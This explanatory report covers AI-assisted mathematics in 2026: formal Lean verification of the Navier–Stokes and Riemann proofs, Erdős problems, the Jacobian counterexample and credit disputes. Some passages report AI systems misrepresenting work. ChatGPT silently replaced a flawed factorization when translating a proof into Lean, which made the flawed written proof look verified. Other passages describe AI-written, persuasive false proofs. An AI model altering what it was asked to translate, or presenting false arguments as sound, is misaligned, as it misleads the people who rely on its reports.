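Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a mistaken proof of this fact and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof relied on factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) = 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original proof was right.

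AI may also help people find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which steps of the Navier–Stokes proof worried them, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They found it slow and delicate to check the two proofs against each other by hand.

### Whether faithful translation is possible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. In a simplified version of their example, a textbook gives a polynomial in n, x and y, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the polynomial is nonzero for all natural numbers x and y. The textbook then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

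The remark is basic algebra if N exists. But if the polynomial is x + y − n, then x = n and y = 0 make it 0 for every n. No number fits the definition of N, so r is undefined. An AI system can still get Lean to accept the remark, because Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

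A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate this passage. For polynomials with enough variables, no program can determine in every case whether N exists. This is even harder than determining whether a given computer program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in every case either.

This argument rules out a translator that handles every text correctly and never gives up, but not one that translates most papers well and flags the rest as needing help. Given the textbook, such a system could report that nobody has shown N exists, or add its existence as an explicit assumption. Human translators have no general method for deciding whether N exists either. The argument does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which involved no undecidable question. A system required to match each written lemma to a formal one might have avoided them.

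### What the mismatch puts in doubt

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the formally proved theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Lean checked a different argument, so its check does not establish that the written proof is correct, and the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other unrefereed paper. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, which is a fair description of the formal proof but not of the written one that most mathematicians would try to read.

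This matters little to a reader who only wants the theorem. If a lemma in the paper differs from its version in the Lean code, a reader who wants to use it would be safer with the Lean version. The greatest risk is to readers who study the paper to learn why the fluid breaks down, since they could spend months on a step that doesn't work. They would at least know that the theorem is true, and the formal proof might show them how to repair the step.

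One remedy would be to have AI write a new informal proof from the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would have to check the translation. That is true, but a reader who doubted a step could compare it with a formal step already known to be valid. People can also write new proofs themselves or with AI. In November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) gave mathematicians another written argument to examine.

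## A Riemann hypothesis proof verified before it was understood, November 2026

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes theorem with a written proof and a Lean proof that did not match each other. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no written proof. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day, before anyone could explain why it worked.

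### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes up to any number x. For x equal to one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. In one form, the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the error in this estimate never exceeds a fixed multiple of √x × log x.

Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function:

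ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a value only when the real part is greater than 1, but a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that wherever else it equals 0, the real part of s is 1/2. Computers had confirmed this for more than ten trillion zeros, but a single exception further out would make it false.

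Mathlib has a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to give ζ(1) a meaningless value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put this theory into Mathlib. The statement therefore existed long before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude.

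### How Alpöge and Claude reached the proof

Alpöge released a note with the proof, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. Its timeline starts on 6 October with an announcement by OpenAI and ends on 16 November.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most ten solutions. A zero is repeated if the derivative is also zero there, as with x² and its derivative, 2x, at x = 0. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was hard to see what could replace repeated zeros in a proof about primes.

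By his own account, Alpöge suggested combining two ideas from a much simpler problem and found the right setting for trying them on the real one. Claude then took over most of the work and, he wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". It proposed imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested a chain of √X lifts, a length that Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

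Outsiders mostly have Alpöge's word for who contributed what, and they also had only his word for why there was no paper. He said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that it would be inappropriate to post such unreadable "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days later that this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. He had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable, so he let the Lean version grow, and he expected most of it to prove unnecessary. The joke gave anyone who believed the theorem because they trusted the announcement some reason to reconsider, but it made no difference to people who had run the Lean files.

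### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a log of the checks he ran at MIT on the day of the release. The log gives finishing times for most of them:

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Lean compiled all 175,187 files | Missing files, or code that Lean cannot process |
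| No time given | Lean listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only the three standard ones | A `sorry` or an added assumption anywhere beneath the theorems |
| No time given | The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte | A doctored definition, for instance of the zeta function |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel went through every compiled file again | A result that some program had put in the files without the kernel's approval |
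| 19:05 | The separately written checker nanoda accepted the exported proof | A fault that only Lean's own kernel has |
| 21:19 | con-leche, a kernel with its own consistency proof, accepted the exported proof | The kind of programming mistake behind the false Collatz proof |
| 21:19 | con-leche compared the theorems with a separate file of statements | A valid proof of some other theorem |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean accepted every compiled file | A fault that the other kernels share but lean4lean does not |

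The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Lean4lean hit its default step limit on five files, which passed after Sutherland raised the limit. When he last updated the log that evening, at 22:05, neither the full Comparator run nor the official kernel's check of the exported proof had finished.

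The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), addressed the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release. It pointed out that the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one because it belongs to Mathlib and experts in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had reported that the code compiled and had obtained the same exported file. To check that the code proves the formal statement, Comparator and con-leche had both matched the theorem to a separate file that imports only Mathlib. To guard against kernel faults, the export had been checked and accepted by Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers in other programming languages. Because they checked the export, malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

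Claude, which found the proof, was also involved in checking it. It had written con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If those had been the only checks, a sceptic could reasonably have asked for more. But a person, Chris Bailey, wrote nanoda, and many other people repeated the compilation. Anyone with a large enough computer can also run con-leche on the exported file, which took Sutherland under four minutes.

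Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that having no paper had one advantage, since readers could not mistake a check of the Lean proof for a check of a different written argument, as they could with Navier–Stokes. They only had to read the formal statement.

### The classical and the generalized hypothesis

The joint statement certifies the classical hypothesis, which is about the zeta function alone. Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a whole family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These multiply the terms of the zeta function by numbers in a repeating pattern. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, gives

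L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

This function helps mathematicians count the primes that leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The generalized hypothesis is that if such a function equals 0 at a point whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, that real part is 1/2. Mathematicians sometimes use the same name for claims about wider families of functions. According to Sutherland's log, the Lean proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, and Alpöge writes in his note that he expects to extend the method with more time.

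Sutherland's checks covered the generalized theorems as well as the classical one, so the machine evidence for their proofs is equally good. But Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the formal statement of the classical theorem comes from Mathlib, while the three about L-functions came with the release, so readers had to examine them from scratch.

Small details matter in such statements. Take the pattern 1, 1, 0, which leaves out every multiple of 3. Its L-function is

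L(s) = ζ(s) × (1 − 1/3ˢ)

The second factor is 0 whenever 3ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 0 and at infinitely many evenly spaced points above and below it, all with real part 0. The formal statement excludes points with real part 0, and it would have been false if it had included them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an explanation of why the release's five theorems state what they are meant to state, and to a second full set of checks from the University of Waterloo.

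### Masullo's draft

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. According to 财联社's Chinese news report *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), Masullo began the work about twelve years earlier as a graduate student at Stanford. His adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript closely for months. Conrad and Vakil had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year and announce the proof after enough experts had checked it. Alpöge's announcement led Vakil to post the draft early.

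About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. One key calculation appeared to be wrong, and another step did not follow. The part meant to draw the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, without the statement or proof of the central theorem. Masullo said the draft was not fit to circulate and he knew it had many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

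People used AI to find the mistakes in a proof written without it. This required little trust in the AI, because mathematicians could directly examine any step a model flagged as suspect. A model's report that it had found no mistakes in 940 pages would have been far less useful.

### Which proof deserved more belief

The Lean proof could reasonably persuade even someone who started out extremely doubtful. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, asked about the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days, had answered 0.05%, or one in 2,000. For someone who began with that estimate to become 99% sure, the checks would need to have less than about one chance in 200,000 of passing a false proof, however many attempts Claude had made. By the evening of 21 November it was reasonable to believe they did, because a false proof would have had to get past several separately written programs, including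 con-leche.

The main evidence for Masullo's proof came from the process: twelve years of work by a trained number theorist, and months of reading by an expert who thought it worth a year's visit. This is much better evidence than most claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis have, and it was a good reason to take the approach seriously. But it could not make up for the missing proof of the central theorem. A gap of that kind would have shown up as a `sorry` in a Lean proof, but in a long manuscript somebody has to find it by reading.

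We can learn little about human and AI mathematicians from the comparison, because Claude's proof was complete and formal while Masullo's was an unfinished draft. If Claude had written the 940 pages and Masullo the 17 million lines, the Lean proof would still have deserved more confidence. The checks gave people excellent reason to believe the classical hypothesis, but they could still ask whether Masullo's route to the generalized one would work.

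### Certainty without understanding

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In the 1990s mathematicians had argued about the opposite problem, important insights announced without complete proofs. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned in 1993 that others can't safely build on such results and have little reason to fill in the details, because the credit has already gone to someone else. One of their examples was William Thurston's theorem about the shapes of certain three-dimensional spaces. They thought such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". They proposed that authors label speculative work as such, and that the people who later prove it receive a large share of the credit.

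Thurston replied in 1994 that mathematics aims to advance human understanding and that proofs are one means to that end. He recalled that when he was young he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers, and proved one theorem after another. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. Plenty of questions remained, but his papers had conveyed his results without the way of thinking that produced them. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he therefore put much of his effort into helping others learn the ideas. His experience suggests that a stream of correct theorems can damage a field even when a person proves them.

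De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe both problems by distinguishing logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, explain to others and use elsewhere. In their view, a genuine proof is both. In the past, nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true, so proofs were usually both. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

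After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, De Toffoli and Duede concluded that OpenAI had supplied an answer but not a solution. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium Problem, explains on its site that a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they apply the same argument to Alpöge and Claude's result.

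They are right about what was missing. Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that a proof contains methods, distinctions and links to other problems, and that the theorem only summarizes these. Enayat uses this to explain why mathematicians want more from AI than certificates of truth. Someone who has only the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis cannot adapt the argument to another problem.

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, so "empty" is too strong. Hundreds of published results assume some form of the Riemann hypothesis. One of them concerns the Miller–Rabin primality test, in which a composite number may pass some rounds by chance. Gary Miller's original 1976 version was deterministic but relied on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, if that hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n fails the test with some base no greater than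 2(ln n)². Testing a 100-digit number would then take at most about 106,000 bases, and a number that passed with all of them would be prime.

Until November, a list of those passed rounds proved a number prime only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true, but now it does so unconditionally. Nobody has to understand theta lifts to use it. The practical gain is small because other ways of proving numbers prime already existed. However, many other theorems that depended on the hypothesis became unconditional at the same time.

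The word "solution" also raises a difficulty. If an argument must be intelligible to people to count as a proof, the same file could fail to be a proof in November and become one the following year, once somebody had learned to follow it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since they care about what a community of mathematicians can do with an argument. It would be clearer to say that the theorem was proved on 20 November but mathematicians did not yet understand the proof.

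### Acceptance first and explanation later

Some mathematicians were content to accept the theorem and wait for the explanation. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland, who called the result "a human triumph" but acknowledged that much work remained to understand its details. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the proof's ideas would take years.

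Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. He listed three AI-assisted results announced that day, starting with the one that people had digested most:

1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. They had written a proof that people can read.
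2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. People could read this proof too, after a fashion, and its strategy was clear. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a further argument shows that an exact solution lies close to it. But someone still had to write the proof up properly.
3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis had only its huge Lean proof. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

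All three had Lean proofs and relied heavily on AI, so neither fact explains the differences between them. In an earlier lecture, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on explaining it, until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It deduces the classical hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it derives from published theorems. The guide does not prove the main inequality but reduces it to thirteen further claims, and it identifies which parts it takes from the Lean code. A reader can therefore learn how the last stage of the proof works but has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

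This partly supports the idea that explanation can follow acceptance. The certificate made it worthwhile to start on a guide at once, because the guide's author knew there was a valid argument to find. But nobody is obliged to finish such work, and Jaffe and Quinn's worry about credit applies to it too. The person who explains a theorem may get much less recognition than the person who announced it.

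### Whether AI proofs have to be hard to read

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof. According to Rubinstein, the new version proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All six kernels accepted it. The original's 17 million lines therefore did not reflect how much argument the theorem needed, and Alpöge had been right to expect a drastic simplification.

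Short proofs are not always easier to follow. Sernau's team also posted an edition meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Neither edition replaces an explanation in ordinary mathematical language.

Other AI proofs were much easier for experts to work with, including one in the same part of number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The weaker claim keeps the zeros of the zeta function a fixed distance away from the line where the real part is 1, but does not say that their real part is 1/2.

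Another case from October concerns two problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of n places. The obvious methods take about n² and n³ steps, and many researchers had assumed that nobody could lower the exponents. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that they can be lowered, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Their paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Ignoring overhead, the first improvement saves about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers. The result is therefore valuable almost entirely for refuting the assumption and for the ideas in its proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could improve the proof only because they had understood it.

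On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page proof, with Claude as its author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space leaves one line, its axis, in place. The problem asks whether every operation of a similar but more general kind, on a certain infinite-dimensional space, maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The paper describes an operation that does not. An internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it before a formal version passed the checkers. A five-page proof can still be very hard, but a specialist can check it line by line by hand.

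These three cases show that an AI proof can be readable, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. People heard about them partly because they were unusual, and in the 3SUM case two experts did some of the work. Avigad and colleagues found most of the papers in OpenAI's October release impenetrable. People also produce unreadable proofs, such as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, but with more effort. Hales's team spent years on that proof, even with a written one to start from, while Alpöge could publish 17 million lines that neither he nor anyone else had read through. If he had waited five more days, he could have published a version with 76,000 lines.

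## Mathematical discovery outside universities and journals, 2026

Alpöge released the Riemann proof to the public before any referee or journal had seen it. Other people who made discoveries with AI in 2026 had no university post, and at least one could not check his own results. Such cases seem to show that AI can greatly increase what people are able to do. They also show what can go wrong when results skip the usual stages of review.

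### What the usual route filters and teaches

Doctoral students spend years learning what people have already proved and which shortcuts fail, often by working on minor problems. They present their arguments in seminars, where interruptions from the audience tend to show speakers which steps they don't understand. They then post a preprint, a public draft that experts can read immediately. Preprint servers do little checking. If the author submits the paper to a journal, an editor decides whether the result is important enough to send the paper to referees, who look for mistakes and for earlier work that the author missed.

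Mistakes can get through any of these stages. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* reports that the audience applauded Wiles's 1993 lectures on Fermat's Last Theorem, and that a reviewer found a flaw in the proof only later. Riehl thinks mathematics owes much of its reliability to readers, who eventually catch the mistakes in papers that enough people read. That reliability also depends on authors being careful before they claim to have a proof.

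### Erdős problems solved with chatbots

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, some famous and others almost forgotten. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two users of the site in their early twenties: Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. In December 2025 they began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were.

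On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, believing it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked others to search the literature more carefully. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a similar example. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

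By 4 January Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to produce a formal proof. The problem was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

Price's next success was more significant. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as with {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n ln n) for every n in the set, and guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the numbers in the set get larger. Jared Lichtman of Stanford, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in his doctoral thesis, had tried and failed to prove this one. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt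 in April. The model used a formula that was well known in related areas but nobody had applied to this kind of question.

Finding the proof took almost no mathematical training, but specialists had to confirm and explain it. Price says he cannot verify such proofs. He sent this one to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman found the model's text "quite poor", and he and Tao shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. Price and Barreto are coauthors of the resulting paper.

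### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map moves each point of a space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

On 19 July 2026, during the World Cup final, Alpöge wrote on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, which gives a map he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

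1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). They are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second of these, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the new coordinates are

1. −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
2. −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
3. 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

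No map can undo this, because it would have to send one point back to three places.

A sceptic can check the result without knowing how anyone found it, as with Cole's factors. Computing the determinant takes longer but is routine algebra. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that someone had checked the result in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it separately in the proof assistant Isabelle. The counterexample does not settle the conjecture in two dimensions.

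It is less clear how much expertise the search needed. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, and Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautions that the search took more than a one-line prompt and that such work requires real insight. But according to the same article, OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou said an internal model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. If so, an expert's guidance may have helped without being necessary.

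### What these cases show about uplift

Price would almost certainly not have proved Erdős's conjecture without AI, so the uplift was large for him. But we can infer little from his case about what the next person with a ChatGPT subscription should expect. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, draw on a lecture by Tao to explain why announced successes are poor evidence. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out what the work cost and how much mathematicians guided it. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

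Unreported failures can make success look more common than it is. If 1,000 people each try one problem with a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed, and a newspaper could run ten true stories about amateurs who solved open problems. A 1% success rate is realistic for early 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only one or two in a hundred succeeded.

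Even a published total can be misleading. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported results on 13 of 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13/700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were old solutions that the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were actually open.

Comparing the website's record before and after people began using AI has a different weakness, which is that Bloom also added a comment section in August 2025, and this helped people solve problems too. Bloom marked 111 problems as solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI then helped people mark about 100 more as solved within months, mostly by finding existing solutions. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a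 customer-service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, used the comment section to post progress he had made on a problem without AI, and was soon collaborating with Tao.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and five AI models attempted each one once, with no human help and a budget of $300 per attempt. A model had to produce a formal proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, at about $10,000 per solution, and the other models solved none. Further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each, so a single success or failure on a problem can be largely luck.

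This test shows what a model can do alone, whereas uplift is about people. To measure uplift, researchers would need to:

- choose the problems in advance and recruit people with different amounts of training
- decide at random who may use AI, and give everyone the same amount of time
- run the AI on the same problems without people, to see whether the people add anything
- count every attempt, including false claims of success, and search for earlier solutions
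- record how long experts spend checking the answers

The last item matters because Price's success took Lichtman's and Tao's time as well as his own. The problems also could not all be famous, because nearly everyone without AI would score zero, so a trained mathematician would look no better than a beginner. Solved but unpublished problems of moderate difficulty would be more informative.

### Persuasive false proofs and the load on referees

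Mathematicians could once dismiss many bad proofs quickly because they were badly written. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal". In a lecture, Riehl showed an example of what she calls "vibe proving", an AI-generated argument that was clearly written but contained the kind of subtle error an optimistic person might make and reached a false conclusion.

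Bad writing is also no longer a reliable sign of a wrong proof, since correct AI proofs can be very badly written. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) discusses results by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that Lean had checked. The two had started from an AI text that they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". An editor who judged papers by their prose might reject a correct proof like that and send a well-written false one to referees.

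Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people are posting more papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI has generated the proof, checked it and written it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. Careful reading takes a lot of expert work. In the second round of the First Proof tests, thirty experts reviewed 39 AI-written proofs for ten problems. Each proof had two or three referees, so the round required at least 78 reports, and the referees would have to start again for every new AI system.

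Formal proofs could replace much of the work of checking correctness. But Lean would accept a valid proof of Problem 333 whether or not Erdős had already solved it, so someone would still have to judge whether a result was new and worth publishing.

The large number of convincing false proofs is a distinctive risk of AI. People have always sent mathematicians false proofs, but without AI they could not have written nearly so many or made them look so professional. Accidental rediscovery is less distinctive, because mathematicians often rediscovered results before AI, though usually not many at once.

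### Rules for preprints and journals

Under a policy announced in January 2023, the preprint server arXiv tells authors to report significant use of generative AI. It holds them responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it, and tells them not to list an AI tool as an author. The mathematician Harris writes in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026) that most journals also seem to allow only human authors.

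In June 2026, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. As Smithsonian Magazine summarises it, the declaration asks researchers to say when they have used AI, to credit earlier work and to submit their results to peer review. It also warns them not to publicise a claim before other mathematicians have a formal way to assess it. Alpöge's Jacobian post went against this advice, but waiting would have achieved little because others could check the map within a day. The advice makes more sense for a 200-page argument with no formal proof.

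Disclosing AI use helps only if the disclosure is specific. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* describes a journal paper that one of its own authors found suspicious. The journal paper carried a notice that AI had helped to prepare it, but the notice was too vague to show whether AI had polished the prose or written the whole paper.

Companies that publish on their own websites don't have to follow journal rules. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) reports that in September an advisory group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The group also asked them to help pay for people to understand the results the companies release.

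### Whether AI can spoil an open problem

On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that a solution would hardly change weather or climate models, because what such calculations can and cannot do is already well understood. The problem was valuable mainly because working on it could lead mathematicians to new ideas. In his later blog post he called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for gaining understanding.

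Once someone settles a famous question, other people have less reason to spend years on it, even if the first solution taught them nothing. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine.

An AI solution can also lead to further results. In 1946 Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a construction that exceeds it, using ideas from a distant area of number theory. Experts could extract the idea from this proof and build on it. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

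Tao's worry is therefore most convincing for proofs that people cannot follow. Human authors can do similar damage, as Thurston found when his theorems about foliations drove others out of the field. AI increases the risk because a company can work on many famous problems at once and publish the answers long before anyone has understood them. The risk would be smaller if mathematicians gave more credit for a second, clearer proof.

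### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working with Alpöge towards the same Navier–Stokes result when OpenAI announced it. The two were extending Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says that on 15 August he and Alpöge solved the corresponding problem for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

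In a public statement, Buckmaster said he knew of almost nobody else taking this approach, so he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof also used an outside force. He had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. When he asked whether the company had trained its model on them, he got no answer. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had twice pressed for Alpöge, who works for a rival company, to be left out as an author. Buckmaster added that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

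OpenAI gives a different account. On 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. It gave some groups of agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force and others the versions without one. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force and said it would not claim the million-dollar prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit but apologised for one remark.

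OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period includes the August result, but the statement does not cover any earlier drafts.

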